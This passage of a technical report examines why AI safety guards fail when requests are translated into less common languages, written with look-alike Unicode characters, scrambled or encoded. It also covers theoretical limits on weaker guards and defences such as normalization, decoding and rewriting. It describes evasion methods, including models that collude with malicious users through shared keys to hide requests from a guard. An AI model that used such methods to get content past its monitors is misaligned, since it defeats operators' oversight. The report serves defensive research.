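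If a guard allows a step when the request is in English but blocks the same step when the request is in Turkish, the difference must come from how the guard handles the request, because the action and the correct verdict are the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger kept names, dates and amounts intact when translating the requests, and had two other models check that each translation asked for the same actions. Neither researcher reads Swahili or Amharic, and four of the 58 Amharic requests needed repairs.

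Guards also change their verdicts in response to trivial edits. When the researchers altered only the spaces in the English requests as a control, gpt-oss-120b reversed 12.7% of its verdicts. They subtracted each guard's reversal rate on this control from its reversal rate under translation. A second control, six English rewordings including one written by a person, had less effect than translation.

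The 19 guards included large commercial models, open models with general instructions for judging tool calls, and four guards built for agents. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts beyond the control rate. The figure was 2.1% for German, 3.1% for Turkish, 4.2% for Swahili and 4.4% for Amharic, rising as the languages became rarer in training data. Amharic was the only language not in Latin script, so the study can't separate the effect of its rarity from that of its script.

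The table shows how this changed the error rates of eight guards, in percentage points. ShieldAgent and Safiron judge the whole record up to the tool call, so their English rates are not comparable with those of the other guards.

| Guard | False alarms, English | Change, Turkish | Change, Amharic | Misses, English | Change, Turkish | Change, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0 | 0 | 2.3% | 0 | 0 |
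| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | +0.5 | not tested | 1.2% | +0.4 | not tested |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.1 | +5.0 | 2.3% | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +2.0 | +2.8 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.6 | −1.4 | 46.0% | +4.3 | +7.4 |
| Safiron 8B | 18.3% | +0.2 | −0.6 | 58.8% | +3.4 | +3.1 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1% | +2.8 | +1.8 | 10.8% | +3.1 | −0.3 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 43.8% | −3.8 | −3.8 | 8.2% | +1.4 | −1.7 |

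Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically significant increases in misses. Larger open guards tended to block more harmless steps instead. ShieldAgent changed the most verdicts, about 12% in Swahili and Amharic, but its false alarms fell in every language and its misses did not rise significantly.

The effect also varied widely between requests, which the averages don't show. When a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris was in Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92% of the steps that followed, compared with 12% in English. All 1,220 steps come from 58 requests, so a few requests like this one can change a guard's overall rate, and the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

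Misreading is only one possible explanation for the changed verdicts, since a guard could understand a Turkish request and still change its verdict. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's own notes repeat the request in English. TS-Guard and the guards that missed more attacks changed more verdicts on these steps, although they could read the request in English there. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that these guards react to a mismatch between the English notes and the foreign request. Several of the guards that blocked more harmless steps changed more verdicts where the notes did not repeat the request, which may mean that they treat a request in another language as suspicious.

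Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts stayed the same when the request was in Amharic, but also when the researchers withheld the request altogether. It evidently judged the steps from the rest of the record, so its stability doesn't show that it reads Amharic well. It had also produced the translations.

These effects are much smaller than the drop of 30 percentage points that Shan and Yang measured for OpenAI's moderation service. One likely reason is that the tool call, the dangerous part of each step, stayed readable. The agent study gives cleaner evidence that language matters, but it can't show how much worse a guard performs when the harmful text itself is in a language the guard handles poorly.

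### How target models respond in other languages

An interpretation gap also requires a target model that understands the message. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models' own refusals, with no separate guard. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, and ran each prompt ten times on each of 61 configurations (models with particular settings for how randomly they pick words) of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting responses, about 1.9 million in total, for safety.

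A raw failure rate mixes several causes. A model might fail on a Swahili prompt because it refuses too little in general, because it is weak in Swahili, or because that prompt is unusually hard to refuse. The researchers separated these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. For configuration $j$, prompt $i$ and language $L$, their model is

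$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big).$$

In the first bracket, $\theta_j$ is the configuration's general tendency to respond safely, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. In the second, $\beta_i$ is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, $\gamma_L$ is any difficulty the language adds to every prompt, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the remaining difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the result into a probability. If $\alpha_i$ is 1 and the safety tendency exceeds the difficulty by 2, the chance of a safe response is 88%. If the language adds 1 to the difficulty, the chance drops to 73%.

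Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration and two of the five Claude ones. The Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Models are commonly expected to be least safe in languages with little training data, and GPT models often followed that pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with another set of prompts, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were worst in English, though some were different from the first 22. They have no explanation for why these configurations did worst in English.

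A model that doesn't understand a request may look safe because it can't help. The researchers checked Grok for this by having a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, sort its responses into genuine ones and failures to understand. Only 2.2% were failures to understand, and correcting for them changed the rate of unsafe responses by less than one percentage point. Grok mostly understood the requests and refused them. At least for that family, the target model understands requests even in languages with little training data, which is one of the two conditions for an interpretation gap.

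Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, though errors badly distorted some prompts, such as one in which "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme $\tau$ values, native speakers thought 12 involved a foreign concept or sounded different in their culture.

A target model that refuses more often in a language can offset its guard's higher miss rate there. Suppose a guard misses 20% of harmful requests in English and 30% in Bengali, and the target answers the missed requests at Grok's average rates. Then 4.4% of the harmful English requests get a harmful answer, compared with 3.7% of the Bengali ones. If the target instead refuses less often in the languages where its guard misses more, the higher miss rate is multiplied by a higher answer rate.

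Models also refuse harmless requests at different rates in different languages. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found more refusals of harmless prompts in Indian languages than in English in all 20 comparisons. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the reverse for Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral sentence-completion prompts in English and none of the Swahili versions. The English refusals were often for prompts that mentioned race, so particular English words may have triggered them.

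### Guards trained in many languages

The obvious fix is to train the guard in more languages. Shan and Yang built SEALGuard by fine-tuning SeaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model made for Southeast Asian languages, on 14,800 prompts across ten languages. SEALGuard caught 97% of harmful prompts, compared with 49% for Llama Guard 3 8B, and 99% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Its false-alarm rate works out to about 0.6%.

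That test was probably too easy. The safe prompts came from a collection of ordinary instructions and the harmful ones from safety datasets, so a guard could do well by telling the collections apart. The training and test prompts also shared sources and a machine translator. The low false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that a guard would allow harmless messages that sound dangerous.

Yang and colleagues' guard, MrGuard, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that explains its verdict in the user's language. They trained it on English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, first on close translations and then on versions full of slang and local references. On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts, its F1 score was 91.0 in those five languages and 86.9 in French, Hindi and Swahili, which it had not been trained on. WildGuard's score fell from 65.4 to 34.3 across the same two groups.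 MrGuard also scored above 96 on MultiJail, but all of MultiJail's prompts are meant to be harmful, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100.

The newest multilingual guard judges responses as the target writes them. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports an F1 score of 83.1 across 17 languages, compared with 78.1 for the best earlier guard, a version of Qwen3Guard with five times as many parameters. HaloGuard's training and test data both came from the PolyGuard project, which may have raised its score. *IndicGuard* (2026) covers ten Indian languages and English, with no false alarms on XSTest. *BabelSafe* (2026) includes a benchmark built from regional AI laws in their original languages and a guard that bases its verdicts on written policies.

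Claimed coverage is much higher. Qwen3Guard's developers list 119 languages, and the benchmarks for *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard for agents, cover 133. But a guard may still judge text badly in a language it accepts. Sabadin and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and three simpler systems in 11 languages, using pairs of similar-looking hateful and harmless statements. They measured how often each system ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one (50% by chance) and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers.

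In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than a native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. The test also showed that the false-alarm rate alone can mislead, because a system that can't recognize hate in a language may flag very little of anything and so seem to treat that language's users fairly.

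### When an unfamiliar script looks like an attack

Training a guard on more languages can introduce false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its guard was first trained on data in which only the harmful prompts had been translated. That version flagged harmless sentences in other scripts, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Because all its training examples in Chinese characters were harmful, it had learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm.

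Such a guard blocks nearly everything its Chinese-speaking users write, so it can block a harmful Chinese request without understanding it. It will score very well on a test that contains only harmful prompts.

To fix this, the developers translated each harmful prompt, along with a harmless one on the same topic, into 46 languages. They wanted each language to appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a prompt's language would carry no information about harm. This was harder in languages that the models preparing the data handled badly. In an Amharic pilot, a model checking whether translations had kept their harmful meaning rejected 29 of 30 translations that the developers' other checks confirmed as accurate. The developers switched that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

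The table shows the error rates of the two finished versions, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Languages | False alarms, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Misses, 0.8B | Misses, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
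| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |

The developers conclude that the balanced data only partly removed the fault, because false-alarm rates in every other group are well above the English rates of 4.3% and 2.4%. But those English rates don't match the English row in their own table. In that row, the rates are almost the same as those for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic script, so a non-Latin script alone no longer explains a high false-alarm rate.

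The Indic and Southeast Asian rates are still very bad. The published averages fit the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a test set that includes only Hindi from the Indic group and only Thai from the Southeast Asian group, so each of the two rates probably represents a single language. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in these groups, but harmful examples make up an even smaller share of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data (25%) than of the Indic (29%) or Southeast Asian data (30%), so the cause remains unclear. A fivefold increase in size reduced the false alarms only slightly and increased the misses.

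### How well the prediction fits

The evidence gives clear but limited support to the prediction that misses cluster in text the target understands better than the guard. Most guards miss more harmful text outside English, and Grok's refusals show that a target can understand requests in those languages. But many of the misses would have happened in English too. If a guard reads English without difficulty and judges what it reads equally well in every language, its English miss rate reflects bad judgement, and only the increase in other languages can come from misreading.

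On that assumption, misreading could account for about 43% of the misses by OpenAI's moderation service in the other languages Shan and Yang tested, where the miss rate rose from 40.3% to 70.6%. The share is about 18% for Llama Guard 3 8B and about 14% for Nemotron Nano 9B with Amharic requests. These are rough upper estimates, because judgement probably also gets worse outside English.

SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, is the clearest counterexample. When the researchers gave it a guard's instructions without fine-tuning it, it caught only 15% of the harmful prompts, but after fine-tuning on roughly 1,500 prompts per language, it caught 97%. So few prompts can hardly have taught it Thai or Burmese. They more likely taught it what to flag or how to recognize the datasets, and in either case it had understood most of the prompts it missed earlier.

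Training in English can also carry over to other languages. Yang and colleagues report that GuardReasoner, a guard trained on 127,000 English examples, scored 90.1 on the multilingual Aya set in MrGuard's five training languages and 90.3 in three others. On RTP-LX, however, its score dropped from 78.5 in the first group of languages to 61.4 in the second.

*'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) also argues that misreading is not the main cause. Five models labeled the same content differently in Urdu script and in English translation in a median of 18% of cases. The paper attributes this to the script rather than to poor comprehension. But when the models judged English versions from two different translators, their labels differed between the two in about 14% to 23% of cases, so much of the 18% may come from translation.

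The prediction also concerns only misses, while several guards erred in other languages mainly by raising false alarms. No study here measured how well the guard and the target each understood the same messages. A researcher could have both translate a set of harmful messages into English, then compare the guard's miss rate on messages it translated correctly with its miss rate on messages that only the target translated correctly.

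## Encoded and obfuscated text, and the limits of a weaker guard

Text can become hard to read without a change of language. It may use unusual characters, contain misspelt or scrambled words, or be encoded. This creates a dangerous gap if the target can still work out a harmful meaning and the guard cannot. Zychlinski and Kainan note in *Broken-Token* (2025) that researchers have repeatedly got harmful requests past guards in this way.

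### Characters, tokens and encodings

Many Unicode characters look alike but have different numbers. For example, the Cyrillic alphabet has a letter that looks exactly like the Latin "a". If one replaces the other in a word, a person sees the same word, but a program that compares numbers finds a different one. Some characters are invisible, such as those that mark where a line may break, and others are variants of ordinary letters, such as the wide Latin letters in Japanese typesetting. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) specifies ways to detect the security problems such characters can cause.

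A guard and its target may receive the same unusual characters but interpret them differently, because only one model learned in training which word the characters stand for. The two models may also receive different characters, if software removes invisible characters from one model's input but not the other's.

Tokenizers add another difference. A single changed letter can make a tokenizer cut a familiar word into several unfamiliar pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the possible tokenizations of a string $x$ as

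$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \{\, t \in V^* : \text{decode}(t) = x \,\},$$

where $V^*$ contains every sequence of tokens from the vocabulary $V$. The word "time", for instance, could be one token, two tokens or four single letters. A tokenizer always chooses the same member of this set, the canonical tokenization, and a model trains almost entirely on canonical tokenizations. Two models with different tokenizers can therefore both read ordinary text well, since each has learned its own tokens. Problems start when an unusual spelling produces token sequences that one of the models has rarely met.

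A reversible encoding replaces text with other characters using a rule that anyone who knows it can undo. Software routinely uses encodings, for example to send files as text. A target may have learned the common ones in pretraining, or it may have a tool that runs code to decode them. A guard that hasn't learned the encoding and has no such tool can't read the original text.

### How well models read damaged text

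The prediction that better targets will widen the gap depends on targets being able to read text that weaker models cannot. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, found a large difference of this kind between the models of the time. They scrambled the letters of each word in 418 sentences from recent news and asked models to restore the originals. Their score is the share of the damage that a model repaired:

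$$\text{recovery rate} = 1 - \frac{\sum \text{ED}(\text{original}, \text{recovered})}{\sum \text{ED}(\text{original}, \text{scrambled})}.$$

Edit distance (ED) is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. GPT-4 scored above 95% even when every letter in a word could move. The other models did much worse once the first and last letters could move too.

Cao and colleagues also scrambled mathematical word problems. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. If GPT-3.5 had been guarding GPT-4, scrambling would have impaired the guard's comprehension far more than the target's. Both models are long out of date, and the test involved no harmful requests, but the result shows how switching to a stronger target can create an interpretation gap.

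More context might not help a guard read scrambled words. *Word Form Matters* (2025) tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters and found that they reconstructed such words mainly from the letters, with little help from the rest of the sentence.

Scrambling changes both the spelling and the tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the tokens by leaving the text unchanged and giving models different tokenizations of it, either random or character by character. A user normally can't do this, because the application's tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi later ran a similar experiment in 27 languages. The table shows how much of its usual performance each model lost on average.

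| Model | Languages tested | Loss with random tokenizations | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that stronger models tend to handle unusual tokens better, though they compared only three models. In the multilingual results, however, Llama and Qwen3 had almost the same average score on normal text (63.9 and 64.7), but Llama's score fell more than twice as much as Qwen3's on unusual tokens. Gemma scored highest on normal text but lost more than Qwen3 when given single characters. A guard could therefore match its target model on ordinary benchmarks but read damaged text much worse.

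The problem is also worse in languages whose words a tokenizer already splits into many pieces, so it adds to many guards' weaknesses outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi reduced it by fine-tuning models on varied tokenizations, which helped across languages even when the training text was all English. Guard developers could try the same fine-tuning.

A guard may inherit some tolerance of oddly tokenized text from the model it is built on. Zheng and colleagues traced this tolerance to instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to answer requests instead of continuing a text. Before that stage, models seemed to interpret such text correctly but treated it as misspelt writing and imitated the mistakes. Fine-tuning a guard to output verdicts might preserve or weaken the tolerance, but neither experiment included a guard.

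These results support only part of the prediction. Some targets can read badly damaged text, and models differ widely in this ability, but the experiments did not measure whether the gap grows as targets improve.

### What a guard can tell from an output alone

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) takes older computer science results about what any checking program can decide and applies them to guards that judge the meaning of text rather than look for fixed words or patterns.

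Their first result rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever accepts a certain input. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do. Any guard that had to approve harmless programs and block malicious ones would therefore get some wrong.

The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also applies to programs, not ordinary sentences. And it doesn't rule out a cautious guard that approves only programs it can verify, which would avoid misses but raise false alarms.

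Their second result covers text of limited length, so it avoids the problem of unlimited memory. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user asks for to its answer.
- The policy forbids a transformed version of a harmful text whenever the user can reverse the transformation.
- The guard sees only the output and doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

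Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all strings up to length $n$, and $P$ the set that the guard may allow. The theorem states that

$$P \in \{\emptyset, \Sigma^n\},$$

so the guard has to block everything or allow everything. Suppose it wants to allow "The weather is fine" and block some harmful text. A reversible transformation exists that exchanges the two. The user might know it, in which case the sentence about the weather would be the harmful text in disguise. Since the guard can't rule this out, it has to block the sentence. The same argument works for every other sentence it might want to allow.

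The conclusion is extreme because the theorem treats a possible disguise as a certain one. A real guard can estimate how likely a disguise is, and a remark about the weather almost never hides anything. A user who doesn't yet know the harmful answer also can't easily design a transformation that turns it into a chosen innocent sentence. Users are more likely to ask for a general encoding, which often produces strange-looking text.

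A guard that also sees the request has another advantage, because the request may contain the instruction to transform the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the second theorem doesn't cover guards that judge inputs and outputs together or that read the model's activations. They recommend treating the problem as a computer security problem, for example by limiting which data and tools a model can use when some of its input comes from people the operator doesn't trust.

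### Guards with less computing power than the model

Most guards do much less computation than the models they protect, to keep costs and delays down. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there can be a model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful answers, such that no guard much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In the proof, the harmful prompts are messages that take more computation to read than the guard is allowed.

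The theorem assumes that the guard may have learned from the model's answers in training but can't examine the model's weights. The guard also has to let ordinary harmless prompts through, since a guard that blocked everything would never miss a harmful prompt. The main assumption, which comes from cryptography, is that certain puzzles are quick to create but can't be solved quickly, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe this but have not proved it.

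Greg Gluch, who coauthored the theorem, lectured on it at MIT in April 2026. *Lecture 18*, the notes by Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), states the limit on the guard more exactly. If the model can take about $t$ successive steps for each token, the theorem covers guards whose number of successive steps grows more slowly than $t^{\varepsilon}$, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and the model took a million steps, the limit would be around a thousand. These figures are only an illustration, because the theorem describes how the step counts grow, not what happens at a particular size.

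This is a much larger difference than "the guard is smaller" might suggest. Ball and colleagues cite the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as an example of a guard far smaller than leading targets, but a guard that took a tenth of the target's steps would not clearly fall under the theorem. Parameter counts also don't measure successive steps, since a network can do much of its work in parallel. A small guard that reasons at length before its verdict may take more successive steps than a large model that answers at once.

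As Marinov and Fitzgerald explain, the theorem's proof builds a new model around an honest one, and the new model finds and follows the hidden requests. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any existing model is vulnerable. Anyone could trigger the behaviour, because the model and the user don't need to share a secret, but an honestly trained model might never look for such messages. Ball and colleagues reply that real models have developed unexpected harmful behaviour too, and that an outside guard should work whatever model is behind it. The second point is persuasive for a regulator that has to oversee models it cannot inspect, but it matters less to a company that trained the model it is guarding and can test which disguised texts that model can decode.

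Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output guards that holds even if the guard has more computing power than the model. The proof constructs both the model and the measure of harm, as the restatement in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes clear. Discovering the harm would take far more computation than the guard or the model can do. A business plan whose bad effects appear only years later might be an example. The theorem has little bearing on outputs that an ordinary reader would recognize as harmful, and Ball and colleagues agree that guards for such outputs are easy to build.

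### Why equal computing power would not be enough

The theorem about prompts would not apply to a guard with as much computing power as its target, because the guard would have time to read any message that the target had time to read.

But a guard that has time to read a message may still be unable to understand it. It might not have learned the encoding, or might lack the earlier message that explained it. It could also understand the request and misjudge it. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that someone could design inputs to fool the guard itself. They also say that its developers would first have to make the guard safe, which is the same problem they had with the target. If the developers succeeded, they could use the guard in place of the target.

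*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, the earlier version of Ball and colleagues' paper, contains two further theorems about a model that cooperates with a malicious user, through either a shared secret key or the model's public key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical guard can then recognize the user's messages, even one with more computing power than the model, because it lacks the secret key. In both theorems, the model is working against its operator. For ordinary models, the more relevant limits are gaps in the guard's training and context, and its errors of judgement.

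### Unicode normalization

Operators can remove many differences between characters before the guard sees the text. Unicode's NFKC normalization turns wide letters and similar variants into ordinary ones. It doesn't change look-alikes from other alphabets, because a Cyrillic letter isn't a variant of a Latin one. The Unicode Consortium publishes a separate table for look-alikes, which matches about 6,565 characters to the ones they resemble.

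The two methods can conflict. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, counts the cases and points out that the Consortium intended the table for detecting look-alikes, not for normalizing text. For example, the long s in old printed books looks like an f but stands for an s. If the guard received the text with an f and the target understood an s, normalization would have created a difference instead of removing one.

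Normalization can work well against the characters it covers. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), an input scanner for agents that make payments caught instructions written with look-alike, invisible or wide characters, with no separate decoding step. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that checks 93 patterns against four versions of each input: the original, a normalized one, one in lower case and one with repeated characters shortened. Keeping the original protects against a normalizer that destroys evidence, but each extra version is another chance for a false alarm. If harmless text set off the filter 1% of the time in any one version, checking all four could raise the rate to as much as 4%.

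Normalization can also damage harmless text. Converting Cyrillic letters to Latin ones garbles Russian, and removing invisible characters can misspell words in Persian and several Indian languages. An operator could normalize only the guard's copy, but the guard and the target would then receive different strings.

Web developers learned to normalize text before checking it. *Normalize strings before validating them*, a coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute, describes a program that looks for angle brackets, finds none, and then normalizes the text. Normalization turns two variant characters into real angle brackets, so the program accepts a script tag. An application that normalized a prompt only after its guard had approved it would make the same mistake.

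### Decoding before judging

Normalization doesn't help when the whole message is encoded. The guard in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) therefore searches each prompt for encoded passages, decodes them, and labels the result as decoded before classifying it. According to the paper, the classifier would otherwise confuse encoded prompts with harmless ones.

A decoder works only for the encodings its developers include. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested this defence on an agent's outputs, where the guard had to stop a secret from leaking. Decoding the output before checking it stopped leaks in every encoding the designers had anticipated, but failed against one they had held back for the test. This fits the earlier prediction that fixes for individual cases leave room for similar failures.

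Text can also have several layers of encoding. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* did not test its scanner on such text, but it proposes decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and checking the result each time. This seems to contradict a web security rule. CWE's *Incorrect Behavior Order*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises developers to decode input before checking it but never to decode the same input twice.

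The purpose of both recommendations is to check the text in the form the next program will use. A web application decodes its input a fixed number of times, so the check can decode it the same number of times. But a language model may decode a message once, three times or not at all, depending on its abilities and on what the message asks. The guard has to allow for all these possibilities, so it will sometimes judge a version of the text that the target never reads.

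Decoding causes few false alarms if the guard judges the decoded text by its content. However, a guard may learn to treat encoding itself as a sign of harm. Programmers often paste encoded data into their questions, and *Reflex-Guard* warns that legitimate prompts can have the same structure as disguised ones. *SingGuard-NSFA* addresses this by pairing each kind of disguise with a harmless look-alike. One harmless example asks why web addresses write a space as "%20", and another contains an order number that mixes letters and digits. A guard trained only on the harmful half of such pairs would probably learn the same kind of shortcut as the early version of HaloGuard, which treated Chinese characters as a sign of harm.

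### Refusing what the guard cannot read

A guard could instead block any text it can't read, without trying to find out what it means. BoxLang, a programming language for web applications, has a decoding function that can work this way. BoxLang's *Canonicalize* documentation explains that ordinary users don't encode data more than once, so a program should treat multiply encoded input as an attack.

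Zychlinski and Kainan propose a cheap way to recognize unreadable prompts. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words, but have to build encoded text from short pieces. The average number of characters per token is therefore lower in encoded text:

$$\text{characters per token} = \frac{\text{number of characters}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

In one of their examples, GPT-4o's tokenizer split a 613-character passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. An encoded version of the same length took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. Their best threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92 characters per token, so a filter using it would have allowed the original and blocked the encoded version.

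Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method with four tokenizers on about 20,000 English prompts and 100,000 encoded versions. It classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly with every tokenizer. Even if all the errors had been false alarms, it would have blocked only about 2% of the English prompts.

Real traffic includes Chinese and Arabic text, which also has few characters per token, so the filter can't distinguish it from encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan run a second tokenizer, trained mainly on English, to identify a text's script. This prevents the false alarms, but they did not test encoded text in those scripts. They also propose checking a few tokens at a time to find an encoded passage inside a normal prompt. A product code or a chemical name could fill such a short window, so this version needs its own test for false alarms.

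The method measures how unusual a text is for a tokenizer, which is only a rough guide to whether a guard can read it. A message in everyday words with a prearranged second meaning would pass. So would the messages in Ball and colleagues' proof, which look exactly like harmless ones.

In theory, a classifier that may decline to answer can do much better than one that must always choose. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 method by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the classifier applies every rule, from a chosen set, that fits its training examples. If any two of these rules give different answers for a new input, the classifier declines to answer. If they all give the same answer, that answer must be right, because the true rule is one of them. With enough training examples, the classifier will rarely decline an ordinary input.

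The guarantee assumes that the chosen set contains the true rule, which nobody can confirm for a question like "Is this message harmful?" Refusals are also guaranteed to be few only on inputs like those in training, so users who write in a language or style missing from the training examples could face many more.

*ClawGuard* (2026) describes a defence for agents that run commands on a computer. Instead of refusing a heavily disguised command outright, the defence asks the user to approve it before it runs. Legitimate but unusual commands can therefore still run. But the user may be no better than the guard at interpreting the command, and may approve out of habit if the requests come often. Asking for approval also can't protect against a user who wants the harmful result.

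### Passing on only the guard's own text

A guard could also restate each message in plain words and have the application send only the restatement to the target. If the guard missed the meaning of an encoded passage, its restatement wouldn't contain that meaning, and the target would have nothing to decode. This comes closest to the sanitizers that protected browsers by encoding their output, because the guard no longer has to predict how the target would read the original.

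In the report's earlier notation, the guard turns its reading into a new text $w$, and the target reads that text instead of $x$:

$$w = W(R_G(x, c_G)), \qquad \text{target's reading} = R_T(w, c_T).$$

In step $W$, the guard writes a restatement, $w$, which the target can still interpret differently from the guard. Plain language has no counterpart to HTML encoding, so bad wording can add an unintended meaning.

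The guard must also avoid copying, because quoting a passage it doesn't understand passes on the hidden meaning. But many harmless tasks depend on the exact text. Someone who asks for help with an anagram would get a useless answer if the guard had already solved it, and a programmer can't find a bug in a paraphrase of the code.

In the earlier worked example, the guard missed 270 harmful requests because it misread them and 30 because it misjudged them. If its restatements carried none of the meaning it had missed, the 270 would no longer reach the target as harmful requests. The other 30 would still get through, perhaps in clearer wording. If the guard also misread a third of the harmless messages written in the same unusual ways, the target would answer the wrong question in each of those cases. The false-alarm rate would not include these failures, because the guard would not have blocked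 the messages.

Some existing defences rewrite a small part of the text. Before the target receives the text, the sanitizer in *enclawed* (2026), software that hardens AI assistants, removes invisible characters and visibly labels lines that imitate the start of a new speaker's turn. Its developers don't claim that this stops all prompt injection. One of its protections depends on an invisible character that the sanitizer inserts after removing all the others. Any later program that cleaned the text the same way would remove that character, much as Internet Explorer lost the quotation marks that had kept an attribute safe.

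Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about guards that rewrite messages. It uses watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's choice of words that let its developer recognize the text later. According to the theorem, if a watermark can survive a certain kind of edit, there can be a model and harmful prompts whose hidden content survives it as well. Some watermarks survive light editing, so a guard that only corrects spelling or replaces a few words may leave a hidden request intact. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so the theorem doesn't rule out a guard that rewrites the whole message.

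Glukhov and colleagues describe the most restrictive version, in which the application accepts only inputs and outputs from a pre-approved list. For example, a bank's assistant could turn every message into one of 50 approved requests, such as "show my balance". If it misread a message, it could carry out the wrong request, but only one from the list.

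## Guards that see less context than the model

Suppose an operator uses a second copy of the target as its guard. Both copies read any given text in the same way, so one function $R$ describes both readings. A gap can still exist, because

$$V(R(x, c_G)) \neq V(R(x, c_T))$$

is possible whenever the guard's context $c_G$ differs from the target's context $c_T$. For example, a user pastes in a threatening letter to a neighbour, asks about its punctuation, and then writes "Make it shorter and more direct." A guard that receives only the last message reads a harmless editing request, while the target has the letter. DOMPurify had a similar problem when it cleaned HTML without knowing which element would surround it.

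### One message without its conversation

The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes a setting that makes the guard check only the latest user message, which can reduce costs in long conversations. Some guards can't check a whole conversation at once. According to Mozilla.ai's page *Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's guard accepts only a single prompt and is not designed to judge responses.

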